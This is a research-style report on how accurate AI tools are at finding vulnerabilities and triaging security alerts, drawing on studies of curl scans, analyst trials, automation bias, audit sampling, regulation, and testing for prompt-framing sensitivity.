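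Better models probably explain much of the recovery, but curl also stopped paying for reports just before the recovery began, which removed the reward for submitting invented flaws. Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, and people from more than 25 projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, said they saw the same trend. Their answers make the end of curl's payments a less likely explanation, although Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who saw no change had less reason to answer.

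Stenberg also received the results of a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code, run by someone with access to the model. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

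He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools that had already scanned curl. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year, though he notes that they had easier bugs left to find. He still considers AI tools in general significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and this judgement is more credible because he has criticised the publicity.

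In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and the proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

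91 per cent of the findings described a real problem, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability. Many came with a program that reproduced the problem, which can prove that curl misbehaves but not that an attacker could gain from it. Whether an attacker could gain is a matter of judgement, and projects judge this differently. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, while Mozilla assumes that all memory errors of certain kinds could be exploitable. The same model could therefore have a much higher confirmation rate at Mozilla than at curl.

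The flood of vulnerability reports has changed how the curl project handles them. The maintainers accepted none in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes immediate relief and time for other work. He did not yet know whether the pause had given attackers an advantage. The backlog the maintainers feared did not arrive in the first week of August, when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that more people can help assess them.

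### Assistants in operations centres

There is much weaker evidence of accuracy from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks and investigate alerts. The largest field study found for this report covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one organisation asked GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31 per cent of the tasks were about understanding commands and 22 per cent about writing or editing text. About 41 per cent of the interactions were one-off questions, and only some of the analysts kept using the model.

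*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked as analysts while building an assistant for their centre. It reports that the 45 analysts made the decisions themselves. Such records show that people found the model useful for explaining unfamiliar data, but not how well it would decide which alerts to dismiss, because the analysts mostly didn't ask it to.

The same paper describes a test of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors, while summaries that analysts and a model wrote together could save effort and were easier to read. An analyst can check a false statement against the records, but has to know the incident well to notice a missing detail.

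In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners who had used language models and identified 15 uses. Interviews can show what people rely on a tool for, but interviewees can't report attacks that nobody noticed. A tool's popularity or approval among users also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier deployment of a tool meant to explain an AI system's outputs. Analysts used it little, and it did not make them more accurate.

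Vendors' success stories also leave out the model's errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The story is good evidence that a model can help in such a case, but a bank can't work out how often it would help without knowing how many frauds the model missed and how many legitimate transfers it flagged.

### A crash can't confirm that code is safe

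One crashing input proves that a bug exists, but proving that a program has no such bug requires ruling out every possible input, which a search that finds nothing doesn't do. Running test cases therefore removes false alarms, but it can't recover a flaw the model never flagged. It can even increase the number of missed flaws if the system discards real ones that it failed to trigger. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, and a tester can confirm them only by knowing what the program should not have allowed.

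Suppose that 20 of 100 files contain a flaw, and that a system reports a file only when it has a working test case for the flaw. With 60 per cent recall, it finds 12 flawed files and misses 8, so 9 per cent of the 88 files it passes are flawed. With 30 per cent recall, it finds 6 and misses 14, so 15 per cent of the 94 files it passes are flawed. Precision is 100 per cent in both cases. Someone who sees only the confirmed flaws can't tell which recall the system has, so they don't know how far to trust a file that passed.

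The Mythos report on curl included the verdict "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, among the areas covered. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a use-after-free, a type of memory-safety flaw, in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The maintainers rated it high-severity, the first such flaw in curl since 2023. The scan missed the flaw if it was already in the code in May; otherwise, the verdict may have been right at the time. The security team had needed only hours to reject four of the report's five claimed vulnerabilities, but it had no comparable way to test the claim that curl had no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

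Other reports from May suggest more clearly that scans miss vulnerabilities. Halfway through its release cycle, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, including the only one the Mythos scan contributed. Some of the other eleven may have been fixed before the scan or been outside the directories it covered, so recall can't be calculated from them, but they make it unlikely that the scan found nearly everything. Mozilla also says that Firefox still contains undiscovered bugs.

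Before its Firefox search, Anthropic ran something closer to a recall test by asking Claude to find known vulnerabilities in older versions of the browser. It reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced "a high percentage" of them but doesn't give the number, and it warns that some may have been in the model's training data.

None of these accounts compares results for the same code under different wordings or input sizes. Mozilla adjusted its prompts over time, but its published totals don't show how each change affected the results. The Mythos report on curl opens with the remark that finding anything in the most heavily used parts of the code is unlikely, because so many people have already examined them, and the scan found nothing there. Stenberg writes that this was correct, and he may well be right, but expecting the code to be safe could also have led the model to search those parts less thoroughly.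 Only repeated scans of the same code, with and without the remark, could separate the two explanations.

Projects that receive large numbers of reports are also tempted to let a model screen them, which changes the model's task from finding flaws to dismissing reports. *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from February, lists "AI security analyzers dismissing valid reports" among the problems AI has brought. If the model rejects a valid report, nobody may ever look at it again, as with dismissed alerts.

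## People working with models, and rules for oversight

Organisations usually guard against a model's mistakes by leaving the final decision to a person. How well this works depends on what the person does when the model is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Researchers can measure it only if some of the recommendations are wrong, and several studies of people using language models for security work included no wrong recommendations.

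### Students with and without a model

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to two groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The researchers rated spotting phishing messages and ranking passwords by strength as easy, and matching defences to types of attack as hard.

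The students with a model did better on most questions that had a definite answer. The largest gap was on a legitimate message in the phishing task, which 88 per cent of them called harmless, compared with 18 per cent of the unaided students. A group of ten can't produce a share of 88 per cent, so some of the students with a model presumably didn't answer. Their written advice was also broader. Ninety per cent recommended multi-factor authentication, while the unaided students mostly wrote about password complexity. But only unaided students suggested fingerprint login or explained where to place the mail server in the network.

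The model also made answers more alike. Every student with access to it matched redundancy (spare systems and copies of data) to ransomware, compared with 55 per cent of the unaided students. If a whole team consults the same model, its members may all make the same mistake, and asking a colleague will no longer reveal it. The paper's text contradicts its chart on this point, describing the aided students as often matching redundancy to the wrong threats.

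Students could choose when to use the model. Nearly all of them used it to rank passwords, but some decided how to contain an incident without it. Those who used it were more often right, although they may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Pekaric and colleagues conclude that models can increase automation bias, especially among less resilient people. The evidence for this is weak. They didn't deliberately include wrong advice, and they don't report how often students switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Scores on a resilience questionnaire correlated strongly with accuracy in the aided group (0.92), but the standard deviation of those scores was only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. The correlation therefore depends on differences of a point or two among ten people. They call the study exploratory and don't report assigning students to the groups at random.

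Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, counted the answers that people changed. They had 34 people judge emails with help from Llama2-7B, and 24 people with computer-science training judge network traffic with help from GPT-4. None were professional analysts. With the models' help, the network group caught 75 per cent of intrusions, up from 59, and the email group caught 94 per cent of phishing emails, up from 91. The network group always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of its improvement.

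Across both tasks, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after good advice in 28 cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice in 8. In another 14 cases, they ignored good advice and stayed wrong. Too little trust therefore led to more wrong answers than too much, partly because the models were seldom wrong (9 per cent of responses about emails and 13 per cent of those about network traffic).

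In the phishing task, people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded sure. According to the published regression, a definite statement such as "This is a phishing email" multiplied the odds by about 4.8. Relying on how sure the model sounds makes sense only if it is more often right when it sounds sure. In the tests on threat reports, GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

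### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the ten-month study, mentioned in the previous section, of 45 analysts using GPT-4 at the security company eSentire. Typical requests were "what does this command do?" and "make this better". *AI cybersecurity study*, a news item from CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

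eSentire's setup may explain part of this pattern. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could rarely have judged a whole alert. Use was also uneven. One of the 45 analysts asked roughly 600 of the 3,090 questions, and 34 used the model only lightly. Singh and colleagues studied the questions but did not assess whether the answers were right.

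When asked to explain a command, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. An analyst who only wanted to know what a command does may therefore see the model's assessment of whether it is an attack before forming their own view.

### Professional analysts and a false all-clear

The most direct evidence on wrong advice comes from Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested the company's own product with 167 external security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Five were malicious and 20 were harmless. One group of 52 had no help. Another of 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email, could read its reasons, and knew that about 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

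The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave false verdicts to two emails in each analyst's set. One was a malicious email marked "not malicious", with a justification adapted from a similar harmless email, and the other was a harmless email marked "malicious". The table shows how often the analysts judged each kind of email correctly.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Unaided analysts | Analysts who saw the verdict |
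|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 52% | 46% |

Only the differences in the two middle rows are statistically significant. The false all-clear raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17 per cent (about 9 of 52) to 46 per cent (about 26 of 56).

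Across all the emails, the agent's verdicts hardly changed how many attacks the analysts caught. Unaided analysts detected about 82 per cent of the malicious emails and aided analysts about 81 per cent, while false alarms fell from 36 to 16 per cent of the harmless emails. The aided analysts did slightly better on attacks that the agent had found but much worse on the one it had missed, where a human check matters most.

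Some of this deference was reasonable. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so it made sense to flag any email with more than a 20 per cent chance of being malicious. An email that the agent had cleared had only a 5 per cent chance before the analyst read it, so it was sensible to want stronger signs of an attack than for an email with no verdict.

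The figures fit a shift in the analysts' threshold. For emails the agent cleared, the distance between malicious and harmless ones, calculated as in the first section, was 1.34 for unaided analysts and 1.18 for aided ones. The all-clear made analysts much more willing to dismiss an email but only slightly worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. The aided group saw the flagged emails first, so the missed attack came in the middle of a long run of cleared ones. A third group of 59 judged the emails in the same order without seeing any verdicts. Their results could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the published comparison of error rates leaves this group out.

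Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails that the agent clears, because they will probably agree with it. But analysts disagreed with 54 per cent of the false all-clears. At the agent error rate used in the trial, skipping those emails would reduce detection from 81 to 70 per cent. Analysts would otherwise have to read 20 emails to find, on average, half an attack. Skipping them may be reasonable for routine phishing, but not where one missed attack could be disastrous. The claim that the agent makes analysts up to 6.5 times as productive is hard to check, because the published times are inconsistent. The average is 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 per harmless one, but 50.5 seconds for all emails together.

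Experiments outside security often find less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, the experiment tested only whether people act on false information. It didn't test whether they overlook a problem because the system didn't raise it, which is the error that a wrongly dismissed alert leads to.

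*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and the survey suggests that many other participants had little reason to check the advice. In Bono's trial, however, nearly half of the participants missed the attack, even though they were professionals doing a familiar task and earned more for speed and accuracy.

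### How a reviewer becomes a formality

When attacks are rare, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is checking anything. One email in five was malicious in Bono's trial, but only ten of the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example came from attacks. A reviewer who confirmed every dismissal in that example without reading it would be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Neither the reviewer nor a manager would notice a problem from the results, and a reviewer who almost never sees a missed attack gets little practice in recognising one.

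Deferring to a model can have worse consequences under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical experts examining tissue samples, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure. But the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. This part of the study gives only descriptive figures, because too few assessments remained for a firm statistical test.

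Overruling a tool also takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many alert queues could create the same problem, for instance if an analyst can confirm a dismissal with one click but has to write a justification to reopen the alert.

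A written explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. The agent in Bono's trial typically justified a "not malicious" verdict by saying it had found no evidence of phishing and the sender's branding looked legitimate. Readers can't tell from such an explanation whether the search was thorough or careless. The trial didn't test verdicts without explanations, so its results don't show how much the explanations added to the effect.

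A summary can mislead in a way that is harder to notice, because it determines what the reviewer sees. In *CogSLLaM*, Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of a model that reports a "widespread intrusion campaign" when its sources describe unauthorised access at two regional utilities. They propose a design for software that would compare each claim in a summary with the sources, but report no tests on users. The omissions in the earlier test of incident summaries make their concern reasonable.

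Framing can also pass through the model to the reviewer. Suppose a contributor describes a code change as a harmless clean-up, and the model repeats this in its summary. The reviewer then reads the contributor's claim as if it came from an independent analysis. A second opinion based on the same summary would have the same weakness.

Practitioners are aware of some of these risks. Thurner and colleagues interviewed people at 17 organisations, who said that as they delegated more work to models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks through over-reliance. A majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Interviewees also said competitive pressure left them little choice about adopting the tools.

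### Confidence scores as a safeguard

Showing analysts how sure a tool is might help them decide which verdicts to check. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report large benefits from doing this well, but their results come entirely from a simulation. The simulation used two conventional classifiers trained to sort network records into attacks and normal traffic, not language models. They also plan a study with 40 people, which has no results yet.

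The simulation used fixed rules in place of analysts. A simulated analyst who trusted raw confidence scores escalated an alert only at 70 per cent or more. One with the improved display escalated at 9.1 per cent or more, which is the right cut-off if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. For one classifier, the second approach reduced missed attacks from 32,490 to 2,286 but raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396.

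A lower cut-off will always catch at least as many attacks, so the simulation shows the value of choosing the cut-off according to costs. It can't show that real analysts would respond to the display this way. The proposed warning for uncertain cases had no effect in the simulation because it was an instruction to escalate alerts with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, all of which were already far above the cut-off.

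### Five ways to organise oversight

An analyst who judges a case before seeing the model's verdict starts from an independent opinion, but can still be talked out of a correct one. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI system's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. These figures don't show whether seeing the advice first would have done more harm. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying a system's output reduced over-reliance but risked making people ignore good advice.

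The main practical benefit of judging first may be that it leaves a record, so a team can count how often the model's advice corrects its analysts and how often it misleads them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment on security alerts in which software automatically logged each time a participant changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. Judging every alert first would use up the time the tool is meant to save, so a busy team could do this only for a random sample of cases and the most serious ones.

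A reviewer needs access to the raw evidence to notice what a summary leaves out, but access isn't enough. The analysts in Bono's trial could open the full text of each email, a list of its links, screenshots of the pages behind them and safe copies of the attachments, yet nearly half still accepted the false all-clear. Given the experiment on effort, making the evidence easier to reach than the verdict could help. For example, the screen could show the login records the model relied on and display the model's conclusion only after the analyst has opened them. None of these studies tested that design.

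A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes, so the second should not see the first one's verdict, which would act as another anchor. Suppose two analysts each have a 46 per cent chance of missing an attack that the tool has cleared, as in Bono's trial. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in 21 per cent of cases. If the same features of the email deceived both, the figure would stay at 46 per cent. With independent errors, escalating whenever either analyst objects would also raise false alarms from 14 to 26 per cent of correctly cleared emails. These figures are calculated from single reviewers' error rates, and the studies described here did not test pairs.

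Requiring approval before an irreversible action, such as wiping a computer, lets a person stop a false alarm from causing damage. Bono's figures give a rough idea of how well this might work, although the analysts judged emails rather than approving actions. Four of every five emails the agent flagged were malicious. The analysts confirmed 88 per cent of the malicious ones and, wrongly, 54 per cent of the harmless ones. If each confirmation had triggered an action, about 87 per cent of the actions would have been justified, compared with 80 per cent without a reviewer, but the analysts would also have blocked 12 per cent of the justified actions. An approval step can't catch a missed attack, because a dismissed alert never leads to a request for approval.

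Auditing the alerts that the tool has dismissed addresses that gap. A reviewer checks a random sample of them for attacks without relying on the tool's summary. But finding no attacks in the sample can be much less reassuring than it seems.

In the earlier example, the tool escalates 127 of 10,000 alerts and dismisses the other 9,873. Suppose a team checks 300 of the dismissed alerts and finds no attacks. If a share p of the dismissed alerts came from attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on that share is about 1 per cent, or 99 alerts. The team expects only ten attack alerts in total, so it can't rule out that the tool missed all of them.

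| Attack alerts among the 9,873 dismissed | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,380 |
| 3 | 9% | about 6,200 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,450 |
| 10 | 27% | about 2,550 |

A tool that missed every attack would pass this audit nearly three times out of four. Repeating the audit helps, but slowly. If the samples from 30 such batches contained no missed attacks, the upper bound would still be about 99 missed alerts, but out of an expected 300 attack alerts. The team could then say that the tool probably misses no more than a third of attack alerts, provided neither the tool nor the attacks had changed over that period.

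A random audit can still reveal that a tool is dismissing many attacks. To find rarer misses, a team could concentrate on suspicious dismissals, such as those where the model's searches found nothing or another detection tool gave a different result. The team should find more missed attacks for the same effort if it chooses those criteria well. However, it can't use the results to estimate the total number of misses unless it also samples the remaining dismissals.

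*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system that includes such audits. The system writes and revises its own triage instructions, using analysts' past decisions. It may dismiss alerts only with instructions that would have caught every attack in a recent set of 100 alerts. If it finds no such instructions, people handle the alerts. Once the system is running, the design calls for checking a sample of the alerts it has closed, and a single missed attack triggers a new round of revision.

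On 150 later alerts of each of four types, the instructions still caught every attack for three types but only 81 per cent for the fourth. Instructions that caught every attack in past alerts could therefore still miss later ones. Some of the sets also contained few attacks. One of the later sets had only five, and catching all five is compatible with a true recall as low as 55 per cent. The correct answers came from the analysts' decisions, so an attack they had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

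### Official rules and guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls "automation bias". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

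Most tools for alert triage or code review probably fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, though recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding. Article 14 could still cover a tool that also controls physical safety equipment. It could also cover one that evaluates employees' behaviour to find insider threats, since Annex III includes some systems for monitoring workers.

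An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists both automation bias and aversion to algorithms as risks, which fits the experiments where people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Neither document sets a minimum for how many of a system's errors a reviewer should catch.

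Stricter advice applies to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. A plant could formally comply by having an operator approve each of a model's recommendations, but if the operator has only seconds to decide and sees only the model's summary, the model is in practice making most of those decisions.

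## How to test a tool before relying on it

To decide how closely to supervise a tool, a team needs to know how often the tool is wrong and what makes its answers change. Published results are a weak guide because they come from other models, other prompts and other organisations' data, so the protocol below uses the team's own cases. It assumes the tool reads an alert with its related log records and answers "dismiss" or "escalate", but the same steps work for code review.

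1. Fix the facts. Save the exact alert, records and background for each case. A tool that searches live data may receive different records in each run, and the tester could then blame the wording for a change in the evidence.
2. Write several versions of the prompt, each with one change, such as an earlier verdict or a sentence about the cost of a missed attack. If a version changes two things, nobody can tell which one moved the answers.
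3. Include at least three neutral paraphrases. Without them, a tester may mistake a tool's sensitivity to any rewording for the effect of a particular frame.
4. Run every version several times in fresh sessions, including the unchanged prompt, with the settings the team will use in practice. This shows how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Include harmful and harmless cases, some of them hard to tell apart. With attacks alone, a tool that merely escalates more often looks like a better detector.
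6. Hold back some cases until the team has settled on a prompt. The best of ten prompts on one set of cases is partly the luckiest, and its lead may vanish on new cases, as it did for Liu and Gao's rewritten assurances.

Testing 200 cases with six versions of the prompt and five runs of each produces 6,000 answers. At AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert, the test would cost about $660.

It is easy to change the facts of a test case when rewording it, and to miss the change when checking. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite decision problems without changing the facts, and had another model check the results. In one problem, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster. The rewrite added that this was the only way to prevent it, yet the checker gave it full marks. A person who knows the subject should therefore compare the versions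 line by line.

Held-back cases are a poor test if they closely resemble cases the team has already used. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) generated phishing emails from templates, using separate random seeds for training and testing, but 273 of the 500 test emails still appeared word for word among the 6,000 training emails. The count rose to 493 when digits were ignored. The researchers removed the duplicates before training. A security team has the same problem when one attack raises hundreds of similar alerts, so it should hold back whole incidents instead of picking alerts at random.

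### Flip rates and paraphrase baselines

Hwang and colleagues published their tests in May 2026. The problems covered moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between duties, but not security. The main results come from three small open models, which answered each prompt ten times, with the majority answer counting as the decision. Besides the flip rate, here the share of cases whose majority decision changes, the researchers use a measure of distance that a security team can adopt:

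L₁ distance = Σ_y |p_base(y) − p_frame(y)|

Here p(y) is the share of runs that give answer y. The distance can show a shift that the flip rate misses. Suppose a tool escalates an alert in nine of ten runs under the base prompt and in six of ten under a new frame. The majority decision is the same, so the case doesn't count as a flip, but the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

A tester must state which formula a report uses for the distance. The main text of *Framing Matters* uses the formula above, but an appendix halves the sum, which would make the distance 0.3 in this example. The paper counts a distance of 0.3 or more as large. Its tables give two different figures, 30.5 and 20.9 per cent, for how often Llama's decision flipped with a large distance in one condition. Mixing the two formulas could explain the difference.

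The researchers rewrote each problem in three ways, emphasising a value such as security or personal freedom, the short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid detail. As a baseline, they also made paraphrases that changed only the wording. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate for the frame, then for the paraphrases.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
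| Time | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid detail | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Vivid detail changed 17.4 per cent of Llama's decisions, but paraphrases changed slightly more, so there is no sign that vividness itself affected the flip rate. Without the paraphrase baseline, a tester would attribute those changes to vivid detail. The rates for the other two frames are clearly above the baseline. They may overstate the effect of a randomly chosen frame, because the researchers always framed the problem in favour of the option the model had not chosen.

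Suppose a security team tests 1,000 cases, and 12 per cent of the verdicts flip under a new frame while 8 per cent flip under a paraphrase. The difference of 4 percentage points is a first estimate of the framing effect, but it could be wrong for several reasons.

The new frame also rewords the prompt, and the flips from the two changes do not simply add up, because the tester sees no change when the frame reverses a flip caused by the rewording. If the two acted independently, the frame's own flip rate f would satisfy 0.12 = 0.08(1 − f) + 0.92f, which gives 4.8 per cent. In practice both probably affect the same borderline cases, so they are unlikely to be independent.

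The direction of the flips matters more than the flip rate. Suppose that, across 1,000 alerts, the paraphrase turns 40 escalations into dismissals and 40 dismissals into escalations. The total number of escalations stays the same. If the frame turns 110 escalations into dismissals and 10 dismissals into escalations, the tool escalates 100 fewer alerts. The frame's flip rate is only 4 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's, but the frame lowers the share of alerts escalated by 10 percentage points.

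A single paraphrase is also a poor baseline. If three paraphrases flip 5, 8 and 11 per cent of verdicts, a frame that flips 12 per cent hardly stands out. The team should report all these rates, along with the flip rate between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

### Changes that cancel out

An average can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. Shahriar and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 435 vulnerable functions, varying whether the author was a junior developer or an engineer. The model flagged 12 functions only when the author was the junior developer and 15 only when it was the engineer. The number flagged differed by just 3 (0.7 per cent of the 435), but 27 verdicts changed (6.2 per cent).

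McNemar's test checks whether verdicts that change between two prompts tend to change in one direction. It ignores cases with the same verdict under both prompts and assumes that each change is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The p-values below come from applying the exact form of the test to the published counts.

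| Model | Flagged only for the junior developer | Flagged only for the engineer | Verdicts changed | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 15 | 27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 23 | 28 | 0.0009 |

The two models changed almost the same number of verdicts, but only GPT-5.2's changes clearly favour one direction. Claude's p-value of 0.70 means that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 about 70% of the time. It doesn't mean that the author's name had no effect, since a split of 200 to 200 would give a p-value of 1 even though nearly all the verdicts had changed.

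Shahriar and colleagues interpret Claude's changes as two opposing effects of similar size, but random variation could also produce them. McNemar's test can't distinguish these explanations, but a tester can do so by running the same prompt twice. If about 27 verdicts change between identical runs, the author's name explains little. If only five change, the name probably matters, and the tester can check whether the same functions change in the same direction in a new round of tests.

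A result with a small p-value needs checking too. GPT-5.2's gap was not clearly different from zero in the repeated runs described earlier, and it reversed at temperature zero. The smaller sample in those runs may explain part of this, but a team shouldn't base a rule about authors on the first result.

The test also assumes cases are independent. Fifty alerts from one scan may all flip for the same reason, and the test would count that reason fifty times. One remedy is to resample whole incidents when calculating the uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the cost of a model's decisions on 500 generated customer-support tickets, because they came from only 15 templates.

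Testing many versions produces some small p-values by chance. Shahriar and colleagues ran 144 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, so about seven would have looked significant even if context had no effect. They found 133 significant differences, far more than chance would produce. A team with less striking results can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

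### Enlarging the input, then the problem

To test the effect of input size, the tester starts with short cases that the tool already judges correctly, then adds harmless material in steps, for instance up to 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The tester keeps the decisive evidence word for word the same. The added material should come from the same systems as the evidence.

Each attack case needs a harmless version of the same length, with ordinary records in place of the attacker's. Longer logs contain more oddities, so a tool might escalate every long log. Its recall would then look perfect, and only its false alarms on the harmless versions would reveal the problem.

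Before interpreting any error, the tester should confirm that the software passed the whole input to the model, because truncation can cause the same errors as a model overlooking evidence. Sharma and colleagues padded customer-support tickets to about 30,000 tokens with lines that did not affect the right answer, such as a note that an agent had confirmed the customer's identity. Jev, a commercial model, was as accurate on these tickets as on short ones. Two versions of Laya, a smaller open model, cut off the long tickets without warning and answered anyway.

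Next, the tester picks one input length and places the evidence at the beginning, middle and end in turn. Moving a record in a log also means changing its timestamp, so the tester must check that the new order still describes the same attack. For example, a login must still come before the download it made possible.

Complexity needs a separate test in which every case is the same length. The simplest case might contain one connection to a known malicious address. A harder one might require the model to link a login on one machine to a download on another, and the hardest might require it to follow an account across four machines. The tester adds harmless records to the simpler cases to make them as long as the others. For attack graphs, the equivalent test adds paths and controls while keeping the kind of attack the same, and uses several graphs at each size.

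The team can use the results to set a limit on input size. If recall is 90 per cent at 4,000 tokens, 88 at 16,000 and 65 at 64,000, the team could set the limit at 16,000 and either divide longer inputs or send them to an analyst. It would need to test divided inputs separately, because an attack may span two pieces.

### What to compare the answers with

A team can measure flip rates without knowing the right answers, but it needs a reference to measure errors.

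A team can score a language model against a computed optimum if it has a formal model of the problem and accepts the assumptions behind it. In their general definition, Malacaria and Zhang multiply an attack step's chance of success by the effectiveness value of each control that guards it. In their introductory example, however, an effectiveness of 0.1 reduces the chance by 0.1. A step that would otherwise always succeed therefore has a 10 per cent chance under the general definition and a 90 per cent chance in the example. A solver would return an exact answer either way, but the set of controls might differ, so the team has to settle what the effectiveness values mean before it scores the language model.

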